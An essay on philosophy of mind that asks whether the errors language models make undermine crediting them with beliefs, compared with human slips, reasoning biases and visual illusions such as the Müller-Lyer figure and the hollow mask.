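# Human illusions, slips and brain lesions as a precedent for calling error-prone language models believers and agents

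## Beliefs as descriptions, and where the descriptions fail

People explain and predict one another's behavior by citing beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman carries an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such intentional descriptions work for most of what people do, but psychologists and neurologists have documented failures for more than a century: a habit overrides a plan, a line still looks longer than the viewer knows it is, or a brain injury leaves a patient saying one thing and doing another. Few people conclude from these failures that humans have no beliefs. Users and researchers now describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same terms. Some philosophers, including Cappelen and Dever in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), hold that the most sophisticated models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the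 full sense. But models also make errors that no sensible believer would seem to make. Whether the human failures are a fair precedent for excusing those errors depends on what a belief is and what an error can show about it.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do, using a chess-playing computer to distinguish them. Suppose we want to predict whether the computer will take a knight that its human opponent has left open to capture, when taking it would mean losing a rook a few moves later.

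An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical energy through the machine. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the computer won't move because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and predicts the move from its program: how it lists the legal moves, how far ahead it searches, and how it scores positions. The prediction will be right as long as every part works as designed, but with a strong program this too becomes unmanageable, even for the designers. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player, crediting it with information about the board and the goals of winning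 pieces and giving checkmate, and working out its best move. For example, the opponent predicts that the computer will leave a knight alone because it knows the knight is bait and does not want to lose its rook.

The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, by which Dennett meant only that it is well designed relative to a set of goals. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out how to predict what such a system will do. We credit it first with the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and then with the desires it ought to have, and we predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. If a mouse sees a cat at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right, we predict that it will go right. Without the assumption of rationality, the mouse might believe the cat is there, want to avoid it and still go left, so we could not predict its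 behaviour from its beliefs and desires. Real systems are not perfectly rational, so Dennett starts from the ideal and revises downward wherever experience shows a flaw. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that an ideal standard leaves no coherent way to describe ordinary mistakes.

Dennett concluded from the success of the method that a true believer just is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by it. One can also "predict" that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, so attributing the belief adds no predictive power. For Dennett, a thermostat has a few very thin beliefs about the room and a person has an enormous number, and the difference is one of degree. He also held that beliefs are real even if an observer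 can predict behaviour without them. He imagined Martians who could compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

### When the prediction fails

Now suppose the computer takes the knight. An observer will usually try to repair the intentional description before dropping it. Dennett noted that with people, we first look for something they had not heard or seen, or for a goal that mattered more to them than we had thought, and only later doubt their rationality. Perhaps someone entered the position wrongly, and the computer's record has the rook on a safe square. Then the capture was sensible given that record, and the following moves will be too until someone corrects it. The observer can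 keep the description by attributing one false belief to the computer, and can use that belief to predict further behaviour. False beliefs need what Dennett called "a special genealogy", a history that consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly thinks that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard away.

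Suppose instead that the record is right. The computer's own display rates the capture as a loss, and the computer declines the knight every time it has a minute on its clock, but it takes the knight with three seconds left. No simple set of beliefs and desires about rooks and knights fits all of this, but the program explains it. When time runs short, a routine cuts off the search and plays the first capture on the list. This is a leak, meaning behaviour that the intentional description gets wrong and that a lower-level account of the mechanism explains. If a player has six good moves and picks the fourth, that isn't a leak, because the description never specified which of the six the player would choose. Dennett granted that the intentional strategy can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases either. Behaviour that no known account explains at any level doesn't count as a leak unless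 a lower-level explanation is found.

It can be hard to tell a false belief from a case where the belief description fails. An observer could keep the description by saying the computer believes that captures are good in the last three seconds. Dennett considered a somewhat similar creature that follows a rule of logic on some subjects but not others, so the observer has to replace the general rule with a separate one for each subject. Each addition makes prediction more cumbersome, and after enough of them the observer is in effect predicting from the design. An observer can test a proposed belief by asking what else it predicts. A mistaken belief about where the rook is accounts for the next five moves, while the belief about the last three seconds accounts only for the captures that prompted it.

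During the episode, the observer predicts from the design stance or, if the design has also broken down (a burnt-out chip, say), from the physical stance. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes this order of fallback. In the next game, with time on the clock, treating the computer as a rational player works again, and the observer goes back to it. Dennett saw no inconsistency in such switching, since the same person can play against the machine in the morning and repair it in the afternoon. He also thought that using the concept of belief involves some tolerance of error. At some point we stop testing whether a system is rational and grant it beliefs, and we then keep explaining a mouse's behaviour by its beliefs even after we have tricked it into a stupid one.

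That tolerance has limits. When a duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, we say that it "believes" the thing is its mother, but we use the word hesitantly. Dennett observed that we hedge more when behaviour is less adaptable. But he rejected any fixed allowance for error, which would be like adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. Poor players who average three unnoticed illegal moves per game are still playing ordinary chess, though badly. So no particular error rate marks where belief stops, and an error rate alone cannot settle whether a language model has beliefs. The rate still matters, because attributing beliefs to a system predicts very little if it fails often enough. During a failure, there may be no answer to what the system really believed. Dennett accepted this even for people who deceive themselves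 or seem to hold contradictory beliefs.

### Errors as lost predictions or as evidence

All this assumes that prediction is what matters. Dennett contrasted two views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside the person and conduct is only a symptom. Interpretationists think it is more like having talent or style, which depends on how best to read the person's conduct. Dennett accepted part of each view, holding that the patterns in behaviour are objective but that only someone who adopts the intentional strategy can see them. Strong realists require more than patterns. In the best-known version of their view, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended, each belief is a sentence-like state in the brain, with parts that match the words and causal relations that mirror the inferences. Dennett expected some loosened version of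 this to prove true of people, but he denied that being a believer depends on it.

Stich retells an example of Dennett's about two robots that shows how Dennett and a realist about belief disagree. Ruth copies the inner processes of a woman called Mary. Sally behaves like Mary as far as everyday descriptions of action go, but computes by another method, so her delays and errors may differ from Mary's. Dennett holds that all three have the same beliefs, because the same attributions predict what each will do. A realist can deny that Sally shares Mary's beliefs, and would look for evidence in those delays and errors.

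An interpretationist therefore treats a mistake as a loss of predictive power, and asks how much behaviour the description fails to predict and whether it works again afterwards. A realist treats the same mistake as evidence about the system's internal workings, so one revealing mistake may count for more than a thousand correct answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Maha, who finds her way about a city. She may have a map or may be following a rule about right turns, and an observer can't tell which while she succeeds. If one of the turns is blocked, the rule fails. Getting lost then suggests that she never had a map, although people with maps get lost too.

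In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call arguments of this form against minds in language models the robustness strategy. If a capacity should produce success across a whole class of tasks and a model fails at some of them, one should become less confident that the model has the capacity. Similarly, a tutor whose pupil does well on her arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's begins to suspect cheating or memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept the inference in principle, but only when the absence of the capacity explains the failure better than anything else does.

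### Competence and performance

The usual rival explanation uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. English speakers understand "the mouse the cat chased escaped" but struggle with "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased escaped", although the same rule of grammar builds both. The common explanation, which *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) traces to the early 1960s, attributes the difficulty to working memory rather than to a flaw in the speaker's grammar. It also explains why the difficulty grows with each level of embedding, and why it can change when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun.

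Something similar may hold for models. Chat models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as chunks of text called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the miscount to a limit of perception. The required answer format can also hide a model's competence. A false-belief test checks whether someone grasps that another person is mistaken, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model without chat training may be unable to reply in the required format yet still show this competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Human subjects also often get instructions and practice trials that the models they are compared with do not.

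Others doubt that the distinction between competence and performance carries over to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* finds no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current models handle embedded sentences. This objection concerns only memory and time, so it doesn't count against treating tokens and answer formats as limits on performance. But it does show the danger that "performance" can be used to excuse any failure. The excuse is most convincing when one can name the obstacle, remove it and watch the ability appear, as when a reader works out an embedded sentence with pencil and paper. The distinction also suits realists best, because they can equate competence with inner rules and states. An interpretationist who uses it has to mean by competence the pattern that behaviour returns to when conditions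 are good.

### A character and a mechanism

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, a large neural network learns to predict how text continues in books, news articles, code and web forums. To predict what people write, the network needs some model of those people. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, it has to capture what each of them knows and wants. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Claude's maker Anthropic, propose that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in pre-training. The user talks to that character, and the network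 is something like the author of the story in which it appears. The same output can therefore be described both in terms of what the Assistant believes and wants and in terms of a mechanism that predicts text.

Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, but are more doubtful about speaking of the network's. Their model predicts humanlike behaviour, so they have to explain errors that aren't humanlike. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 when answering a question, then affirmed it in the next line. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but is writing the character in either case. Only text written for some purpose other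 than portraying the character would count against their model. They guess that Haiku contradicted itself because the network represents the Assistant both as someone who says "no" to simple questions like this, perhaps expecting a trick, and as someone knowledgeable, and fails to combine the two.

If the explanation is right, these errors are leaks, because they are predicted by facts about the network and not by the Assistant's beliefs. For "strawberry" the explanation has independent support, since anyone can inspect the tokens. For the sum it is a conjecture made after the fact, and a theory that can blame every odd error on a clumsy author would be hard to refute. Marks and colleagues concede that some outputs do not come from the character. When users asked a chat model to repeat a word such as "company" many times, its output eventually degenerated into text resembling its training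 data, which no helpful person would produce. Marks and colleagues take this to be the network returning to plain prediction. They leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. The possibilities range from the character having all the agency to the network having aims of its own and only playing the character.

Even while the model stays in character, the character's beliefs are harder to pin down than a person's or an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) recommends the intentional stance as often helpful for language models, but warns that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer who catches the Assistant in a contradiction must therefore rule out not only a false belief and a leak, but also the possibility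 that the prompt brought in a different character with consistent beliefs of its own.

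## The argument that human errors excuse model errors

Critics of language models often argue from failures. A chatbot answers hundreds of questions sensibly, so its users credit it with knowledge and plans. Then it gives an answer so odd that they wonder whether it ever knew anything. Cappelen and Dever call this the simple argument from failure. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it named a Dave Yeates, who had supposedly walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered that nobody could. They also cite tests in which models had to plan how to rearrange a few coloured blocks. An early OpenAI model produced a workable plan 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

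Those models are now several generations old. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still stumble on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Cappelen and Dever's reply to the simple argument does not depend on the details of the failures:

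1. Critics infer from a model's failures that it never had beliefs or plans.
2. People also contradict themselves, invent facts, bungle plans and reason badly.
3. People nevertheless have beliefs and make plans.
4. So failures of these kinds do not, by themselves, show that a system has no beliefs or plans.

Few people would deny the premises. Some human errors even require beliefs, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) compares the facts that models invent with human visual illusions and false memories, and recommends tolerating these inventions as a by-product of how models generalise. But tolerating a system's errors does not make it a believer, since we also tolerate the errors of spam filters.

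The argument that humans also make errors refutes only critics who think that any failure disproves a mind. More careful critics say that models fail too often, too badly or at the wrong things.

### Too often, too badly, or at the wrong things

Cappelen and Dever call the objection that models err too often "Below the Bar". Nobody would believe that a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is of Olympic standard, and there may likewise be a success rate below which nothing counts as a planner. They accept this but set the bar low. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Models also improve, so a model below the bar this year may have a successor above it next year.

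They also doubt that anyone has a single success rate at planning. A child planning how to eat a candy bar will nearly always succeed, while the best planner alive will fail at a task whose description takes longer than a lifetime to read. Adults couldn't meet a requirement to match children on every task either, since children sometimes outdo them. So the critic has to say which tasks count and why. A critic can partly do this by choosing tasks where the supposed belief clearly predicts how the model will respond. If ChatGPT believed that nobody can walk across the Channel, it should have rejected the question about the record, however well it answered other questions about France.

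The objection that Cappelen and Dever call Off the Rails concerns how bad the errors are. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, since St. Louis is a large city in the right state. Someone who answers "the Andromeda galaxy" or "only on Tuesdays" seems not to have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also give such answers. When a teacher asks for the capital of Missouri, an eager pupil may announce that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. They add that a wild answer casts doubt on the speaker's understanding only if there is no good explanation for it. For example, "only on Tuesdays" is not worrying if the speaker thought the question was about a yoga class.

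They suggest similar explanations for models. Perhaps the model that failed at the block puzzles could plan but lost track of where the blocks were. Perhaps ChatGPT made up a person who walked across the English Channel because it has a compulsion to answer every question, and this one had no true answer. These are guesses, but the one about memory is easy to test by giving the model a written record of the blocks' positions after each move and seeing whether its plans improve.

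The last objection Cappelen and Dever consider, Bizarre Error, is that models sometimes fail at easy tasks in what look like good conditions, whereas people usually go wrong when a task is hard or conditions are poor, as when they judge the height of a tree in fog. A man who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 is out by ten but can probably add. If he says that 1 + 1 = 3, we begin to doubt it. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also botch easy tasks for no apparent reason, and that conditions may be less good than they look. A hollow mask looks like an ordinary face because human vision relies on most objects curving outwards, yet nobody concludes that people cannot see. Which conditions are normal for people depends roughly on where their capacities evolved. Models were designed and trained instead, so conditions that are normal for us may be abnormal for them.

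### When to retreat to a weaker ability

Explaining why someone failed does not always justify still crediting them with the ability. Cappelen and Dever imagine a gang whose safecracker fails to open the safe. If the gang finds that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, it can credit him with that narrower ability and choose its banks accordingly. If it finds no pattern, because the drill slipped or he couldn't quite hear the tumblers, it could retreat to saying that he can go through the motions of safecracking. That claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't help the gang plan a robbery, which is a reason to go on treating him as a safecracker who sometimes fails. The stronger attribution supports more predictions but is wrong more often, and Cappelen and Dever offer no general rule for judging which attribution gives the better overall picture.

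The test suits Dennett's approach because it assesses an attribution by its predictions. It also shows how an explanation of a failure can count against an ability. When fog makes someone misjudge a tree, nobody doubts their eyesight, because the fog was an obstacle. But a safecracker whose robbery fails because of a biometric lock has reached the limit of their skill. An explanation of a model's error may point to an obstacle or to a limit of the model's ability, and people who offer one often leave unclear which they mean.

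### How much one failure should count

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a robustness strategy on which a failure should make us less confident that a model has a capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes. The size of the drop depends on how often a system with the capacity would fail anyway. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be able to plan or not, and that a model that can't plan would fail a certain puzzle 90% of the time. If one that can plan would fail it only 10% of the time, a single failure should cut our confidence that the model can plan from 50% to 10%. If the puzzle is so awkward that a model that can plan would fail it 80% of the time, our confidence should fall only to about 47%. The argument from human errors therefore depends on how often a model with beliefs would fail, which we can't learn from those errors alone, since they show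 only that the failure rate for creatures with beliefs is above zero.

Human errors can still suggest possible causes of model errors. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and later wrongly report, often confidently, that it included "sleep". The usual explanation is that related words activate one another in memory. Some of the plausible falsehoods that models produce may arise in a similar way, though Grzankowski and colleagues call the parallel only suggestive.

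They also raise what they call the specificity problem, the question of how finely to define a capacity. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If a definition of belief includes that discomfort, a model that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it answers. If belief requires only simple assertions or choices that depend on context, a chess computer may qualify. The same problem affects narrower abilities. If a model adds correctly in ordinary notation but fails when the digits are oddly spaced, whether it can add depends on the definition. Defenders can make their position impossible to refute by narrowing the definition after every failure, and critics can do the same by adding more human traits to it.

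### Obstacles between an ability and an answer

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes several obstacles that can make a capable model fail. One is that a test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar by asking which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test, because they did not also have to produce an explicit judgement about grammar.

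Limits on computation can have a similar effect. Some problems need more processing steps than a model can perform when it must answer at once. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can refine its internal state over many rounds before it produces a word. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars, who needed bigger jars because the ___ were too large. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more, although neither the model nor the question had changed.

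One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf require that the cause of the failure lie in parts of the system other than those that produce its successes, since a defender could otherwise call any difficulty an obstacle. This criterion is not always easy to apply. Models complete letter patterns well in the ordinary alphabet but do worse when researchers shuffle it. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence that models lack a general grasp of analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models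 do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the model's internal workings in such cases.

Other failures are harder to classify. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models made elementary logical errors while writing proofs, yet flagged every one when asked about it separately, and rated most of them trivial. In the paper's words, the models "know locally" but "forget globally". Similarly, we would say that a student who finds her own slips on rereading knows the rule. But a large part of being able to write proofs is following the rules throughout, so the models also lack some of that ability.

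### Cohen's defence of human reason

Philosophers used the distinction between competence and performance to defend people long before anyone applied it to chatbots. In the 1970s psychologists, notably Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, began to report systematic faults in human reasoning. In one experiment, one group judged how likely a man in a personality sketch was to be a lawyer, and a second group judged how likely he was to be a Republican lawyer. When the sketch fitted a Republican but not a lawyer, the second group gave the higher figure, although every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

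In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied that no such experiment could show that people are irrational. He argued that the standards of good reasoning come from people's own intuitions about which inferences are right. A psychological theory of ordinary people's competence has to account for the same intuitions, so it must include the ability to reason well. Cohen therefore attributed errors in the laboratory to other causes, such as an illusion that disrupts performance, ignorance of statistics, or an experimenter's use of the wrong standard.

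This defence does not transfer to models. It depends on deriving the standards of reasoning from human intuitions, and nobody derives them from models' outputs. Training on human writing does not make the defence apply, because that writing includes a great deal of bad reasoning.

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) argued against philosophical defences of human rationality. In one experiment Stich cites, only five of 128 students correctly said which cards they needed to see to check a simple rule. Some people, even after being shown that a card they had ignored broke the rule, insisted that they had not needed to see it. Stich thought it obvious that such people believed their wrong answers, so a believer can be irrational. On Stich's account, when we attribute beliefs to others we assume that they resemble us in the relevant ways, so only errors that we cannot imagine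 making ourselves undermine the attribution.

Stich's account excuses human errors because they resemble our own, so they are a much weaker precedent for excusing model errors. It also gives Bizarre Error a theoretical basis. Few people can imagine denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and affirming it a line later. A defender of models can answer that errors become easier to imagine as we learn more about them. For example, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is easier to imagine once we learn that a model receives words as chunks rather than letters.

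### Can models have their own normal conditions?

Cappelen and Dever would replace the human standard with one drawn from the model's own history. A defender could then excuse any failure by calling the conditions abnormal. Cappelen and Dever deny offering a "blank check", and they exclude ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, because its methods were too narrow and inflexible. But they don't say how to identify a model's normal conditions.

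Developers fine-tune chat models on dialogues with users, so answering a plain question from a user is one of the conditions they trained the model for. If the model gets a simple sum wrong in an ordinary chat, it is hard to blame unusual circumstances. Anyone who excuses an error this way should also be able to describe the abnormal condition before seeing the errors, and the description should predict new failures as well as new successes. The explanation of the "strawberry" error does this, since it predicts trouble with other tasks that depend on spelling.

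Some errors, however, may occur under normal conditions. Stich describes rats that received a dose of radiation after eating food with a distinctive flavour, and avoided that flavour from then on. He suspected that most illness in wild rats doesn't come from food, in which case natural selection has given rats a rule that usually leads to false beliefs. The rule may survive because a needless aversion harms a rat less than eating poison twice. Training may similarly favour answers that sound plausible or please the people who rate them, and a model can give false answers of that kind under normal conditions.

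Narrowing the range of normal conditions also makes success within it weaker evidence for the defender's view. If a model's normal conditions are those that closely resemble its training text, a system that merely recalled bits of that text would succeed under the same conditions.

### What the sceptics can still say

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that models work by recall, which he calls "universal approximate retrieval" in a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote. Thousands of texts explain how to make an apple pie, so a model can assemble a good plan for one from loosely remembered pieces. A block puzzle requires a search through possible moves, and there is little text to remember. This account predicts both the successes and the failures, while someone who says that the model can plan must excuse the failures. By the safecracker test, this is a reason to credit the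 model only with the weaker ability, retrieval. Millière and Buckner also report 2025 work by Kambhampati and colleagues on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The validity of the written steps could be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer was right, and some models did better after training on nonsensical steps.

Cappelen and Dever answer that recall might be a way of planning. They imagine a Clever Mathematician, modelled on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. He also works from his audience's reactions, but so sensitively that he can prove lemmas and use them to prove theorems, and at some point he is simply a mathematician. Whether this reply supports the case for models depends on how well their methods work on unfamiliar material. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to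 trace variables through computer programs whatever the variables were called. They also cite evidence that language models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, though knowledge about the world can override it when the two conflict. Models also now write valid proofs for advanced competition problems. Retrieval would have to be very approximate to explain all this, and would then be hard to distinguish from reasoning.

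Pointing out that people make mistakes does not answer Murray Shanahan's objection to crediting language models with beliefs, because the objection would stand even if the models never made any. In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a simple chatbot, and both correctly say Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask someone else or argue about it, and change his mind, whereas the language model at the core of the chatbot only continues text and cannot check its words against anything. Shanahan accepts "the chatbot knows" as harmless shorthand, but holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them on evidence from the world.

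Shanahan left open whether a larger system built around a model could qualify, and developers have since connected models to tools and environments that can prove them wrong. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) compared people and models learning games whose rules they had to discover. In 119 successful runs, the models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. People accepted 15 in 144 runs and corrected 11, or 73%. The models corrected wrong conclusions about as reliably as people did, but they accepted about five per run, compared with about one every ten runs for people. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since people don't voice every thought.

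Another sceptical paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), holds that people notice their uncertainty and can suspend judgement, whereas models must always produce an output. But a model can output "I don't know", and the models in the proof study recognised their own errors when asked. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that a model would have to be rational to think, and that models would not be rational because they would draw conclusions about bananas from evidence about the word "bananas". *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) replies that their case for the first premise gives us a reason not to deny it, but not a reason to accept it.

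### Evidence for beliefs in a particular model

Even if every objection fails, the argument from human error doesn't show that any model has beliefs, since a lookup table makes mistakes too. For the positive case, Cappelen and Dever rely on the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and they hold that answering questions involves beliefs and intentions.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, split evenly among three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for the probability that a patient had the disease, some asked the model to decide whether to test the patient, and some offered it a bet. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its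 answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet.

So the case for beliefs is stronger for some models than for others, at least for one-off decisions like these. The beliefs also depend partly on the conversation. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from the reasoning it happened to write first. That fits the claim in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that models show real understanding within limited domains but lack the stable internal state of a human believer.

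### Three questions about an error

Whether a model's error deserves the tolerance we give people depends on how frequent, arbitrary and exploitable it is. Its frequency should be measured only over cases where the supposed belief implies a clear prediction. Arbitrary errors are harder to anticipate. Fog impairs everyone's judgement of distance in predictable ways, whereas it is hard to plan for an answer that changes with the order of two irrelevant words. An error is exploitable if someone who understands the mechanism can produce it at will and choose which false answer comes out. A conjuror can mislead almost anyone about where a coin is, but cannot make the audience believe whatever he likes. If a stranger could make a model assert anything by adding a line of irrelevant text, its assertions would be better evidence of the stranger's aims than of the model's beliefs.

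## Visual illusions

Visual illusions are convenient errors to study because almost everyone makes the same error when shown the same illusion, and keeps making it after learning the truth. They also give little reason to stop describing people as believers, because a person can believe that a thing differs from how it looks, and that belief controls most of what they then say and do.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

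In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer noticed that short fins at the ends of a line change how long it looks. If the fins fold back over the line, as on a double-headed arrow, the line looks shorter than an equal one whose fins spread outwards. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes a 1992 experiment in which the arrow had to be about 28% longer than the other line before people judged the two equal.

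The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after you measure them and find that they are equal. In the 1980s Fodor took this as evidence that vision is encapsulated, meaning that a person's beliefs do not change the output of their visual processes. On Fodor's theory the mind contains specialised systems, called modules, each limited to a restricted stock of information. The visual module can use the light reaching the eyes and some general assumptions about the world, but not the reading on the ruler. Fodor was arguing against the view that our background theories affect everything we observe. Most people who have heard of the figure hold the theory that its lines are equal, yet how the lines look is "peculiarly unaffected" by it.

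Suppose a carpenter has measured the two lines. She says they are equal, would bet on it, and would cut two strips of wood to the same length to cover them. We can predict all of this from her belief that the lines are equal. We can't predict from it that one line will still look longer to her, and explaining that requires an account of how vision works. This gap in the prediction affects only how the lines look to her and what she says when asked about it. Before she measured, she probably believed that one line was longer. That was an ordinary false belief, which she held because her eyes are usually right and dropped when she got better evidence.

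Correcting for the illusion without a ruler takes some learning. In a passage that Amir and Firestone quote, Kahneman explains that people who want to stop being fooled must recognise the pattern of fins and remember not to trust their impression of length. But someone who applies this rule at a glance to two finned lines that really do differ in length will wrongly call them equal.

### Illusions as good guesses

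The hollow mask that Cappelen and Dever mention still looks like an ordinary face to viewers who know they are seeing its inner side, and if the mask turns, the face seems to turn the opposite way. They explain that vision relies on most objects curving outwards. This is one case of a more general account, in which the light reaching the eyes fits more than one shape, and we see the shape that is most likely given what the world is usually like.

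Some made-up numbers show how this can produce an error. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 face-like shapes bulge outwards, so the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of a bulging face. From across a room, the shading and the slight difference between the two eyes' views give only weak evidence, say ten times as likely if the face is hollow. Bayes' rule then divides the odds by ten, which leaves them at about 100 to 1 in favour of bulging. The viewer is therefore 99% confident in the wrong answer, even though the evidence favours the right one. As the viewer walks up to the mask, the two eyes' views differ more. If the evidence is now 10,000 times as likely with a hollow face, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of hollow and the illusion should break down, as it usually does for people who come close enough with both eyes open.

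In *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (2002), Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson applied a mathematical version of this account to moving patterns. They assumed that the visual system's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The best estimate of a speed then lies between zero and the measured speed. In the simplest case, if the noise is as large as the spread of speeds expected beforehand, the best estimate is half the measured speed. Noise has more effect when a pattern is faint, so the account predicts that faint patterns will seem to move more slowly than bold ones, as they often do. A model based on these two assumptions reproduced a wide range of known motion illusions.

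On this view, an illusion is an occasional error by a method that is usually right. But the method's guess is the best one only given the information that vision uses. A viewer who has handled the mask knows that it is hollow, and if vision used that knowledge, it would outweigh the general rule that faces are convex. So the account still needs something like encapsulation to explain why the illusion persists.

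The Müller-Lyer illusion is less clearly a good guess. Amir and Firestone describe work by Catherine Howe and Dale Purves, who used a laser scanner to record distances in natural scenes of grass, trees and gentle slopes. In the images, lines with spreading fins tended to come from physically longer objects than lines with arrowheads did, so a viewer who guessed that the finned lines were longer would more often be right. But there are several rival explanations, including that vision averages the length of the line with that of the whole figure, and more than one mechanism may contribute to the effect.

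### Does the illusion depend on culture?

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer figure. Students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while San foragers in southern Africa seemed barely to see it. Segall's team suggested that people become susceptible by growing up around the right-angled corners of carpentered buildings. The result later became a leading example in the argument that psychologists rely too heavily on Western subjects.

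Even if the carpentry theory were right that years spent among buildings shape how people see, learning with a ruler that two particular lines are equal would still make no difference to how the lines looked. The theory is therefore less of a problem for Fodor than it seemed.

Amir and Firestone argue that the theory is almost certainly false. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with spreading fins when the lines were equal. The illusion also survives when curves or dots replace the straight fins, and people experience it when they touch raised lines, even if they have been blind from birth. In another study, nine children in north India looked at the figure soon after surgery for cataracts that they had apparently had since birth, and all nine saw the illusion in every version. Joseph Henrich and colleagues object that nine is a tiny sample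 and that the children may have seen more when they were younger. Amir and Firestone answer that nine out of nine is very unlikely by chance, and that glimpses of light and movement would teach the children little about corners.

The original data also have problems. Segall's team excluded participants whose answers looked confused or biased, which removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu participants would have scored closer to the Western ones. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found a stronger illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga people of India than among the English.

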